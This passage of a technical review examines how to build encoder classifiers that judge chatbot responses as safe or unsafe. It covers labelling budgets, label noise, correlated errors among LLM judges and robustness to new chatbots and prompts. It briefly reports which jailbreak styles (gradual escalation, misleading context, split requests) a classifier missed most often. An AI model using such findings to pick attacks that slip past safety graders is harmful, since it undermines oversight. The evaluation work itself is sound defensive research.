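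Researchers can draw a learning curve for their own criterion by training on, say, a quarter, half and all of their requests, with several seeds each. Each step should add new requests with all their responses, because adding only more responses to the same requests would make the curve level off too early. If the score is still rising clearly at the end, more labels are likely to help.

### Spending a labelling budget

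If the number of labels is fixed, labelling responses to more requests usually helps more than labelling more responses to each request. The table shows the effective sample size of 2,000 labels if r is 0.1.

| Requests | Responses per request | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 183 |
| 100 | 20 | 690 |
| 500 | 4 | 1,538 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

The last option isn't always best. With one response per request, the training set never contains both a safe and an unsafe response to the same request, so the classifier may learn to base its labels on the request's topic instead of the response. Including a few responses per request, from different chatbots, reduces this risk. Adding requests can also bias the training set towards topics for which requests are easy to write or find. If an evaluation will always use the same requests, as SORRY-Bench does, collecting more responses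 to each one is more useful than adding requests.

Random sampling finds few unsafe responses when they are rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that only 0.04% of user prompts sampled at OpenAI involved self-harm, or about four in 10,000. They therefore labelled random texts, texts that their current classifier scored as likely harmful, and texts that it scored close to 0.5. This found up to 22 times as many harmful examples in rare categories as random sampling did. But a search based on the classifier's scores tends to find harm similar to what the classifier already detects, so politely worded harm may never enter the training set.

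In one form of active learning, people label the texts the classifier is least certain about. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated this with Wikipedia comments and tweets that people had already labelled for abuse. They trained a small version of RoBERTa on 20 examples, then repeatedly added the labels of the 50 texts it was least certain about and retrained it, up to 2,000 labels. The model needed only 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the F1 it achieved with all 20,000.

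Active learning helped most when abuse was rare. On Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.807 for training on all 20,000 comments. The 0.855 is somewhat inflated because it is the best test-set result from about 40 rounds. Part of the gain came from a better class balance, since active learning selected far more abusive comments than random sampling would. Most of the abuse was explicit, so harmful instructions in polite language would probably require more labels. Like two-stage grading, active learning tends to miss the classifier's confident mistakes, and people may take longer to label the uncertain texts it selects.

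Synthetic examples can cover cases that searching misses. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write texts for rare categories, which people then labelled. They also made 69,000 examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling in demographic groups for hateful examples and objects such as a "black blanket" for safe ones. These examples raised the average precision-recall score (a measure of performance across all thresholds) for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

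When Markov and colleagues added a much larger set of texts generated by GPT-3, their classifier got worse. They had labelled these texts by what they asked GPT-3 to write, without checking what it wrote, and they already had plenty of good data. Synthetic examples can also teach the classifier to recognise the writing style of the model that produced them. Researchers can reduce this risk by having the same model write both safe and unsafe examples, and by having people check the labels.

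### Why an enriched sample misstates the harmful rate

Active learning, synthetic data and targeted searches for unsafe examples all change the share of unsafe responses in the training set. Suppose 5% of 100,000 responses are unsafe. A team labels 1,000 random responses, of which 50 are unsafe, and 1,000 high-scoring ones, of which 600 are unsafe. The combined sample is 32.5% unsafe, more than six times the true rate.

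Training on this sample also tends to inflate the classifier's scores, as class weighting does. If the selected examples were otherwise typical of their class, the odds of "unsafe" would be about nine times too high, and a score of 0.50 should be 0.10. But responses selected for their high scores are not typical, so this correction may be wrong. Calibrating the scores and choosing the threshold on a separate random sample is safer.

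The team should record how it selected each response and estimate the rate of unsafe responses from the randomly selected ones alone. In the example, 50 unsafe responses out of 1,000 give a rate of 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. That margin assumes the responses are independent, and it would be wider if many of them answered the same requests.

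## How errors in the labels limit the classifier

Some labels will be wrong no matter how many a team collects, and the damage depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, can affect any response, while systematic errors affect the same kind of response each time, as when a rater marks every refusal that mentions a bomb as unsafe. Labels copied from another grader, such as a prompted large model, carry that grader's systematic errors into the training set.

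Label errors are common in public safety datasets. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared each text's label with the labels of the most similar texts to estimate the share of wrong labels in three sets of labelled conversations: 4.5% in SafeRLHF, 7.0% in BeaverTails and 12.4% in Anthropic's Red-Team data. These figures are rough because people did not check every label the method flagged. One BeaverTails response was labelled "unsafe", apparently by mistake, although it told the user that hacking Amazon for free books is illegal. Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced some systematic errors into the Red-Team data themselves when they split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. As a result, a chatbot reply that only asked what the user needed help with was labelled harmful.

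Merging datasets with different criteria also creates systematic errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of BeaverTails, which labels the question and answer together, so a harmful request followed by a refusal is labeled safe. Many other datasets label the request itself as harmful. A team that merges both kinds of dataset may train its encoder on opposite labels for the same exchange.

### What label errors do to a test score

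Random errors in the test labels make a good classifier look worse. Suppose a classifier is right about 96% of responses, and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. With two classes, the classifier agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914

If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier would score only 95%. Researchers who know the label error rate e can calculate a classifier's true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). For a classifier with a measured accuracy of 91.4%, this gives 0.864 / 0.90 = 96%.

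This correction assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. The table shows how the same classifier would score, with the same share of wrong labels, if the errors were correlated.

| Where the classifier's errors fall | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never on a wrongly labelled response | 91.0% |
| On wrongly labelled responses as often as chance predicts | 91.4% |
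| Only on wrongly labelled responses | 99.0% |

A classifier can appear almost perfect when it is trained and tested on labels from the same flawed source. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller studied ten widely used test sets and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Most of the errors were systematic. On the mislabeled images, the models that best matched the original labels did worst on the corrected labels.

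When unsafe responses are rare, even a low error rate on safe responses can make many of the "unsafe" labels wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 responses (3%) are unsafe, and raters mislabel 1% of the 9,700 safe ones. This adds 97 wrong "unsafe" labels to the 300 correct ones, so about a quarter of the "unsafe" labels are wrong. A perfect classifier tested against these labels would have a measured recall of only 76%. By contrast, mislabelling 1% of the unsafe responses would add only three errors to the roughly 9,700 "safe" labels.

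### Why random errors average out

Suppose raters flip each label at random with probability e, and let p be the probability that the correct label is "unsafe". The classifier then learns to predict

P(labelled unsafe) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped (e = 0.1), a certainly unsafe response has a 90% chance of being labelled "unsafe", and a certainly safe one has a 10% chance. A response that would have a 50% chance without errors (p = 0.5) still has a 50% chance. Random errors therefore pull the classifier's scores towards 0.5, but they don't change its labels at a threshold of 0.5 if it has enough data to learn these probabilities.

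With limited data, label errors still make the classifier worse. As a rough rule, n labels with a random error rate of e are about as useful as n(1 − 2e)² correct ones, because the errors shrink the difference between the classes but not the random variation. By this rule, 2,818 labels with 20% errors are about as useful as 1,010 correct ones.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much label errors harm ModernBERT-large's performance. They trained it to answer questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a complaint. A large language model had written the messages and labels, and Khan and Misri replaced some of the labels with wrong ones.

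| Wrong labels added | Training labels | Accuracy lost, in points | Estimated worth in unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 2,818 | 0.2 | – |
| 20%, random | 2,818 | 3.4 | 1,098 |
| 20%, random | 1,413 | 5.6 | 481 |
| 40%, random | 2,818 | 8.7 | – |
| 20%, always the most easily confused answer | 2,818 | 7.4 | 455 |

The loss at 10% is too small to distinguish from zero, but the true loss could be as high as 1.7 points. Each row is from a single training run, so the estimates are approximate. The two results for 20% random errors are close to the rule's predictions of 1,010 and 510 labels, although the rule is for two classes and many of the questions had more.

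Random errors appear to matter less with a very large training set. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same encoder on 127,465 safety examples. Adding 20% random errors lowered its average F1 from 83.0 to 81.5, and adding 30% lowered it to 80.6. A team with a few thousand labels will probably see losses closer to those Khan and Misri found.

Averaging also fails if training continues too long. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* that BERT first learns the general pattern and later memorises individual wrong labels. They avoided most of this damage by stopping training when accuracy on a validation set peaked, even though the validation labels had errors too. Researchers can still follow the advice to train on small datasets for 20 epochs, which is meant to prevent failed runs, if they keep the version of the model with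 the best validation score.

### Why encoders reproduce systematic errors

Systematic errors don't average out because the encoder can predict them from the text. If raters label 80% of politely worded scams "safe", the encoder learns to predict a 20% chance of an "unsafe" label for such responses and classifies them as safe. More labels from the same raters reinforce this error.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues compared random label errors with errors from keyword rules. On English news, replacing 70% of the labels at random reduced BERT's accuracy by only about 10%. For news in Hausa and Yorùbá, a program had assigned topics from word lists, for example labelling a headline "Africa" if it named an African country. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) reports much larger losses on those two datasets. In Hausa, with half of the labels wrong,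 accuracy fell from 82.7% to 47.0%. In Yorùbá, with a third wrong, it fell from 76.2% to 64.7%. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, since the English set had 108,000 training examples, the Hausa set about 2,000 and the Yorùbá set about 1,300.

Khan and Misri's experiment is a cleaner comparison because it changed only the type of error. When every wrong label was the one most easily confused with the correct label, the score fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from the same number of random errors. With two safety classes, each response has only one possible wrong label, so the nearest equivalent is errors concentrated on one kind of response.

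Human mistakes often follow patterns. *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, a project page on errors in language datasets, reports that models learn to reproduce patterns of human error when only 5% to 15% of labels are wrong. Experiments with random errors therefore understate the harm that human errors can do.

### Relabelling

The simplest remedy for random slips is to have several people label each response. If three raters each make random errors on 5% of responses, their majority vote is wrong on 0.7%. The third rater is needed only for the 9.5% of responses on which the first two disagree, so each response needs an average of 2.1 labels.

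Labeling each response several times is worthwhile for test data, but for training it is usually better to label more responses once each. By the rough rule above, 2,000 single labels with 5% random errors are equivalent to about 1,620 correct ones. Using the same 2,000 labels to label 667 responses three times each would be equivalent to only about 650.

Rereading every response labelled "unsafe" is especially efficient when unsafe responses are rare. In the earlier example, rereading the 397 responses with that label would take less than three hours at 26 seconds each and could remove all 97 false "unsafe" labels. It would not find unsafe responses that raters had labelled safe.

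None of this helps if all the raters misunderstand the criterion in the same way. Researchers then have to correct the guideline and relabel the affected responses. If they recheck only the test responses on which the classifier and the label disagree, the classifier's score can rise but not fall, because they will miss the errors that the two share. Researchers should instead recheck a random sample of the test set or all of it, without showing raters the original label or the classifier's prediction.

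### Finding likely errors with confident learning

Confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, uses a classifier to find labels that are probably wrong. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat this until every response has a score from a classifier that was not trained on it. All responses to one request should stay in the same part. The method then sets a threshold for each class:

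t_unsafe = average p(unsafe) among responses labelled unsafe

and likewise for "safe". Suppose t_unsafe is 0.70 and t_safe is 0.95. A response labelled safe with a p(unsafe) of 0.80 is above the "unsafe" threshold, so the method flags it as a likely error. One with a p(unsafe) of 0.55 is not flagged. Separate thresholds help because classifiers are often less confident about the rarer class.

The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the content. Systematic errors break this assumption. If raters labelled most polite scams as safe, classifiers trained on those labels will also score them as safe, so the method will not flag them.

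Confident learning, a method for finding label errors, also flags many correct labels. When Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check the labels it flagged in ten test sets, an average of only 51% were errors. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels to reread, but deleting everything it flags is risky.

Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, tested automatic deletion on three Russian datasets with a BERT model.

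| Task | Training examples | Deleted | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum messages | 49,123 | 4% | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable Russian | 8,524 | 18% | 0.664 | 0.626 |
| Whether one text implies another | 2,337 | 35% | 0.644 | 0.658 |

The only gain was on the smallest dataset, whose test set had about 290 examples, so it could easily be due to chance. Deleting the same number of examples at random lowered the score there to 0.523, which suggests that the examples the method deleted were less useful than randomly chosen ones. On the acceptability task, 1,289 of the 1,567 deleted examples came from the rarer class. On safety data, the method could likewise delete many of the few unsafe examples.

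Zhu, Wang and colleagues corrected suspect labels instead of deleting the examples. They trained BERT on the original and corrected labels and tested each version in two ways.

| Dataset | Accuracy on test labels treated like the training labels | Accuracy where original and corrected labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88.4% → 92.1% | 91.6% → 92.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 86.0% → 91.4% | 90.2% → 91.3% |
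| Red-Team | 79.3% → 82.1% | 82.1% → 82.9% |

In the first test, the same algorithm also corrected the test labels, which made them easier to predict. In a second test, which used only the test labels the algorithm hadn't changed, the gains were only 0.4 to 1.1 points. But this test leaves out the disputed responses, where better training labels might help most.

### Robust training and soft labels

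Researchers have also tried to make training less sensitive to label errors, with limited success. In co-teaching, for example, two classifiers each choose examples that seem correctly labelled for the other to train on. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues tested four methods, and the best improved on ordinary BERT by less than 4 points with random errors and less than 1.5 with errors from keyword-based labelling. Agro and Aldarmaki gained up to 3.4 points on the keyword-labelled datasets with newer methods, but found no significant gains on errors from human annotators.

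Soft labels keep the raters' uncertainty. If four of seven raters call a response unsafe, the target becomes q = 4/7 = 0.57 instead of 1, and the loss for that response is

L = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the classifier's score equals the share of raters who chose the label, so a divided vote no longer trains the encoder to give a confident score. Soft labels also preserve legitimate disagreement among careful raters, but they don't correct errors that all the raters share.

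The main drawback is that each response needs several labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considered using confident learning to estimate human uncertainty instead, but the errors it found in a set of images did not match those that people recognised. Label smoothing needs only one label per response. It moves every target slightly towards 0.5, whether or not raters disagreed. Na tried it on the safety encoder and got an F1 of 82.9, the same as without it.

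### Training on labels from other models

Large models can label hundreds of thousands of responses, far more than a small team could. Researchers use them in several ways:

- *GLiGuard* (2026) kept human labels for safety and refusal, and used GPT-4.1 only to add the type of harm and the jailbreak strategy.
- *DT-Guard* (2026) compared a model's safety labels with the originals, kept the examples on which they matched, and used repeated votes and expert checks for the rest.
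- *Protect* (2025) let a larger model replace the original labels, which changed about 21% of them, mostly from unsafe to safe.

A changed label is an improvement only if the model applies the intended criterion better than the original raters did. Researchers can check this by having people label a random sample of the changed cases.

Taking a vote among several models helps less than it may seem to. If seven graders each made independent errors on 10% of responses, their majority would be wrong on only 0.3%. But models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of r = 0.21 between the errors of ten large-model judges. The formula for effective sample size also applies to votes, and gives

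10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.39, which made nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In a two-class task, nine wrong judges would all choose the same label, so keeping only unanimous labels would not remove these errors.

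Choosing different or better models doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), large models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the commercial classifier that returns probabilities. A classifier can copy such errors from the models that labelled its training data, so agreement with those models is poor evidence of its accuracy, and it needs to be tested against human labels.

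### An encoder trained on seven graders' votes

Jeon and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC ran the largest experiment of this kind on encoder safety classifiers. Seven automatic graders labelled each of their 563,216 request-response pairs. Two were versions of Llama Guard, and the other five were prompted large models, most using prompts from published benchmarks. A response counted as harmful if more than half of the labels it received were "harmful".

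The graders agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 over all responses. Fleiss' kappa has the same formula as Cohen's, but the observed agreement is the average share of rater pairs that agree on a response. Seven graders form 21 pairs, so a vote of five to two has 10 + 1 = 11 agreeing pairs, or 52%. The chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all votes. If a fifth of all votes were "harmful", a kappa of 0.23 would mean that 75% of pairs agreed, compared with 68% expected by chance.

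Much of this disagreement came from differences in the graders' criteria. The StrongREJECT grader and the general Claude grader both used Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different prompts, and their kappa was only 0.03. A majority vote among such graders mixes their criteria, and the result may not match any criterion the researchers would have written.

Jeon and colleagues then made a filtered version of the data, keeping only responses that either no grader or at least five graders called harmful. This removed 45% of the pairs, leaving about 307,000, and raised kappa to 0.81. Kappa was bound to rise because they had removed the responses on which the graders disagreed, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels were correct.

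For the final test, they used 42,899 responses from four newer chatbots to prompts from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate.

| Grader | Flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1% | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 | 4.8% |
| SORRY-Bench prompt, GPT-4o mini | 7.3% | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 | 4.8% |
| JailbreakBench prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1% | 0.781 | 0.507 | 0.615 | 4.8% |
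| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 4.8% | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 | 4.3% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 13.4% | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3.5% | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 | 4.5% |
| General prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.1% | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.1% | 0.236 | 0.447 | 0.309 | 4.8% |
| StrongREJECT prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.1% | 0.172 | 0.900 | 0.289 | 4.8% |

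Both encoders had a higher F1 than four of the seven graders that supplied their training labels, but a much lower F1 than the best two. According to the test labels, about half of the responses the smaller encoder flagged were safe, as were 70% of those the larger one flagged.

Poor training labels may also help explain why the smaller encoder did worse on attacks that ran over several turns. It missed 30.5% of single requests, 33.2% of attacks that escalated gradually, 39.3% of those that built up a misleading context, and 50.6% of those that split the request into parts. The seven graders also agreed least on split requests (kappa 0.10).

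The encoders' clearest advantage was speed. The table gives responses per second on a machine with eight V100 GPUs.

| Responses processed at once | Ettin, 150 million | Ettin, 400 million | Llama Guard 4 | Smaller Ettin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 | 50.3 | 1.10 | 58 times |
| 8 | 244.8 | 101.3 | 1.31 | 187 times |
| 32 | 210.6 | 80.7 | 1.30 | 162 times |
| 64 | 171.8 | 66.6 | 1.20 | 143 times |

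At the best speeds, the smaller encoder could label all 563,216 pairs in 38 minutes, while Llama Guard 4 would take five days. The gap was far smaller in Minko and colleagues' test on a newer GPU.

### A problem with the test labels

The last column of the results table raises doubts about what the test measured. The share of responses that are both flagged and harmful equals the flagged share times precision, and also the true harmful share times recall. Therefore

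harmful share = flagged share × precision / recall

For the SORRY-Bench grader, this is 7.3% × 0.585 / 0.888 = 4.8%. The same calculation for every grader in the table gives an estimate that between 4% and 5% of the test set is harmful.

But Jeon and colleagues say the test labels describe the prompts, not the responses. Both benchmarks contain many harmful prompts, so prompt labels should mark far more than 5% of the set as harmful. A share of 5% is more plausible if the labels describe responses from well-defended chatbots. The labels may have come at least partly from automatic graders' verdicts on the responses. If so, some graders in the table may have helped set the labels used to score them. Until the source of the labels is clear, the scores are weak evidence that the graders agree with people.

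### Whether noise was the bottleneck

Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels, rather than the encoder architecture, mainly limited their classifiers. Their evidence is that dropping contested responses from the test set raised F1 from 0.547 to 0.800 for the smaller encoder and from 0.449 to 0.894 for the larger one.

Dropping contested responses also drops the hard ones, so scores would rise even if every label were correct. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of easy responses and 60% of hard ones, and the test set has equal numbers of both. Its accuracy is 79%, and removing the hard half raises it to 98%. The general Claude grader's F1 rose from 0.319 to 0.999 on the reduced test, although it was never trained on the noisy votes. The reduced test also used the graders' votes to select its harmful responses, which gave each of the seven graders a precision of exactly 1.

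A fairer comparison keeps the test fixed and changes only the training data. The paper's appendix includes such results for the reduced test. The versions are marked "HQ" and "NF", which apparently mean filtered and unfiltered training data.

| Encoder | Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million | Unfiltered | 0.956 | 0.688 | 0.800 | 0.988 | 0.930 |
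| Ettin, 150 million | Filtered | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.978 | 0.883 |
| Ettin, 400 million | Unfiltered | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.851 | 0.993 | 0.960 |
| Ettin, 400 million | Filtered | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.984 | 0.922 |

Filtering raised F1 by about 5 points, far less than the 25 and 45 points gained by changing the test. It also lowered AUROC and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), which measure performance across all thresholds, so the filtered encoders were slightly worse overall at separating harmful from safe responses. Their F1 rose because they flagged more responses, and a lower threshold might have given the unfiltered encoders a similar gain.

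The scores in the main text don't fully match this table either. The smaller encoder's score of 0.800 is the unfiltered result, but the larger encoder's 0.894 matches neither the filtered nor the unfiltered result.

Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate noise, because filtering removed almost half of the training data along with the borderline cases. A control that removed the same number of responses at random, like the one Shevchenko and Bruches used, would separate out the effect of training set size. The results also cover only the easier test responses. They give little support to the claim that noise was the main limit on the classifier, but they don't rule it out.

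Other experiments have examined label noise and architecture separately. Khan and Misri had a second model label their test set, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of items. Only 11% of their encoder's errors fell on those items. Both labellers could have made the same mistakes, so the 11% figure may understate the effect of wrong labels. Na trained an encoder with 395 million parameters and a decoder with 1.24 billion on the same safety examples, and the encoder scored slightly higher (82.9 against 81.4). Like Jeon and colleagues' work, this suggests that the encoder design need not be the main limit, at least compared with a small decoder.

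To test whether label errors limit their own classifier, researchers could have people relabel a random sample of the training data. They could then train the same encoder separately on the old and new labels for those responses, using several seeds, and test both versions on human labels that include the contested cases.

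## Whether the classifier holds up on new models and new prompts

Researchers often use a classifier on chatbots and prompts that did not exist when people labelled its training data. Any difference between the training responses and the new ones is a distribution shift, and accuracy usually falls as the shift grows. The shifts in the studies below range from changing one or two words in the prompt to replacing the requests, chatbots, raters and criterion all at once.

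### A few words changed in the prompt

Qiu and colleagues labelled 2,880 responses from three chatbots to one template, which asked them to translate a sentence containing a malicious instruction. They fine-tuned a Chinese RoBERTa model on these labels. Then they labelled 960 responses to each of two near-copies of the template, one with the cue word "Sentence:" before the text to translate and one with "Text:".

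| Test set | Safe or unsafe, correct | Score for always answering "safe" | Followed the translation instruction or not, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sentence:" | 958 of 960 (99.8%) | 86.4% | 821 of 829 (99.0%) |
| "Text:" | 959 of 960 (99.9%) | 72.1% | 661 of 692 (95.5%) |

The cue word greatly changed the chatbots' behaviour. BELLE, one of the three, gave unsafe responses 50.4% of the time under the original template but only 3.1% with "Sentence:". The classifier still worked on this new mix of labels because the individual responses resembled its training data, coming from the same chatbots and concerning the same 16 groups of people. Its accuracy fell further on instruction following than on safety, so researchers need to check each label separately.

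Qiu and colleagues then used the classifier to label 28,800 responses to ten more prompt templates, and they report no human check of those labels. Five of the templates replaced "toxic" with another adjective, and three asked the chatbot to paraphrase, refine or polish the sentence instead of translating it into Chinese. The classifier labeled 57.0% of ChatGPT's responses unsafe when the prompt asked for a "discriminatory" sentence and 1.0% when it asked for an "unfriendly" one. Some of this difference may be classifier error, since the classifier was trained only on responses to requests for "toxic" sentences.

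### A new chatbot answering familiar questions

Wang and colleagues tested a larger shift with the 5,634 responses in Do-Not-Answer. They trained Longformer on responses from five of the six chatbots and tested it on responses from the sixth, repeating this for each chatbot. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4 with the annotators' guidelines.

Longformer's average accuracy on harm was 98.1%, almost the same as GPT-4's 98.4%. But only 193 responses (3.4%) were harmful, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have scored 96.6%. The gap was larger in macro-F1, where Longformer scored 80.4 and GPT-4 scored 87.1. Longformer's score also varied much more between chatbots, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4.

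We can use the published scores to calculate how many responses each grader flagged. The numbers in brackets show how many of those responses people had also labelled harmful.

| Chatbot tested | Harmful, by people | Flagged by Longformer | Flagged by GPT-4 | Macro-F1, Longformer | Macro-F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3 | 7 (1) | 6 (3) | 59.8 | 83.3 |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 20 (13) | 22 (13) | 88.0 | 85.8 |
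| Claude | 16 | 23 (8) | 16 (11) | 69.9 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 26 (20) | 33 (23) | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Vicuna | 52 | 47 (38) | 48 (43) | 87.7 | 92.6 |
| ChatGLM2 | 85 | 67 (57) | 67 (56) | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| Total or average | 193 | 190 (137) | 192 (149) | 80.4 | 87.1 |

Nearly all of the gap in average macro-F1 between Longformer and GPT-4 comes from Llama 2 and Claude, which had few harmful responses. Longformer found one of Llama 2's three, and finding one more would have raised its macro-F1 on that model from 59.8 to about 68. With all six chatbots pooled, Longformer's recall was 71% and GPT-4's was 77%, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the averages.

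Longformer was also much less accurate on Llama 2 in the harder task of sorting responses into six types. It scored 76.5%, while GPT-4 as a grader scored 91.5%. Both graders averaged 91.3% on the other five chatbots. Llama 2's refusals differed from those in the training data. Its answers to requests for help with illegal activities averaged 144 words, compared with 12 for GPT-4 as a chatbot. Many of Llama 2's responses also fitted several types at once. Longformer labelled 11.5% of Llama 2's plain refusals as "cannot answer" and 9.5% as "disputes the premise".

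Confusing one harmless response type with another doesn't affect the harmful rate. But Longformer also labelled 25 of Llama 2's 939 responses as following the risky instruction, and was right about only three. A team that derived its harmful rate from the response types would have reported about five times Llama 2's true rate.

Longformer ranked the six chatbots from safest to least safe in the same order as people did. GPT-4, as a rater, swapped ChatGPT and Claude, which differed by only two harmful responses. (The paper's table of harmless rates implies that Longformer flagged 11 of Llama 2's responses, not seven, but Llama 2 comes first either way.) But Longformer's ratings showed smaller differences between chatbots. People found 3.7 times as many harmful responses from ChatGLM2 as from GPT-4, while Longformer flagged only 2.6 times as many. False alarms raise the count for a safe chatbot,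 and misses lower it for an unsafe one.

Only the chatbot was new in this experiment; the questions and annotators were the same as in training. The results therefore support using such a classifier to add a new chatbot to an existing benchmark, but they don't show how well it would work on new questions.

### Someone else's benchmark

Once a classifier is public, other researchers use it on data its makers never considered. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested several public graders, including GPTFuzz, the RoBERTa model from GPTFUZZER. They compared the graders' labels with human labels on 600 responses, some of them to requests that included a passage of context.

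| Grader | Agreement, standard requests | Agreement, requests with context | Agreement, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 94.5% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 89.8% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| GPTFuzz | 77.4% | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 71.1% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard | 68.4% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| ChatGLM, prompted | 65.7% | 62.5% | 64.3% |

GPTFuzz had scored 96.2% on its makers' validation data, so it lost about 21 points. A different share of harmful responses doesn't explain the loss, because GPTFuzz would have scored 95.7% on a half-harmful set if its recall and false positive rate had stayed the same. Even with this loss, it beat the much larger Llama Guard. The HarmBench classifier's score is probably somewhat high, because Mazeika and colleagues used the same 600 responses to refine the prompts GPT-4 used to label its training data.

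Three further tests help to explain GPTFuzz's errors. It was right on 96.3% of harmless paragraphs, 68.9% of responses that first refused and then complied, and only 35.2% of harmful texts that answered a different request. HarmBench counts those harmful texts as failed attacks, but GPTFuzz receives only the response, so it can't tell which request the text answers. In these cases it was applying its original criterion to a benchmark that uses a different one. The main test changed the requests, chatbots, attacks, raters and criterion together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the loss.

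Larger classifiers can lose accuracy in the same way, as the HarmBench classifier did in Xie and colleagues' SORRY-Bench comparison.

### Why validation scores give little warning

A validation set drawn from the training data contains the same shortcuts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an extreme case from a competition to classify chatbots' reasoning as safe or unsafe. The training texts were in one language and ran to 8,000–12,000 characters, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and came in more than 15 languages.

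| Grader | Macro-F1, validation | Macro-F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned encoder | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Five large models, prompted | – | 0.551 |
| Several prompts and a refusal detector, combined | – | 0.660 |

Condrey writes that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score, but two others in the table scored lower. Selecting the trained model with the best validation score was still a mistake, since the simple word-frequency classifier beat the encoder on the test.

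He bases his explanation on a related task, distinguishing AI-written solutions from human ones. A "Final Answer" marker typical of one model appeared in 93.6% of the training texts but in none of the test texts, so any classifier that relied on the marker could not use it during testing. A safety encoder trained mostly on ChatGPT's responses could come to depend on ChatGPT's stock refusals in the same way.

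More varied training data helps only partly. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that a RoBERTa detector trained on several pooled datasets still scored far lower on unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks texts, could be high even when, at a usable threshold, it labeled most human writing from new domains as AI-written. Detecting AI-written text is a different task from safety grading, but Jeon and colleagues had the same threshold problem with their larger Ettin encoder.

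Tuning the threshold of only one classifier can also make it look better than it is in a comparison. *Baszta* (2026) compared two Polish safety classifiers on unfamiliar data, and the new one seemed to lead by 0.699 to 0.619 in macro-F1 because its threshold had been tuned while the other's was left at 0.5. With both tuned, the new classifier scored 0.929 in micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all categories. The older one scored 0.903, less than the 0.910 from labeling every text "crime". Validation macro-F1 varied by less than 2 points across 62 training runs with different settings, so tuning those settings further would have gained little.

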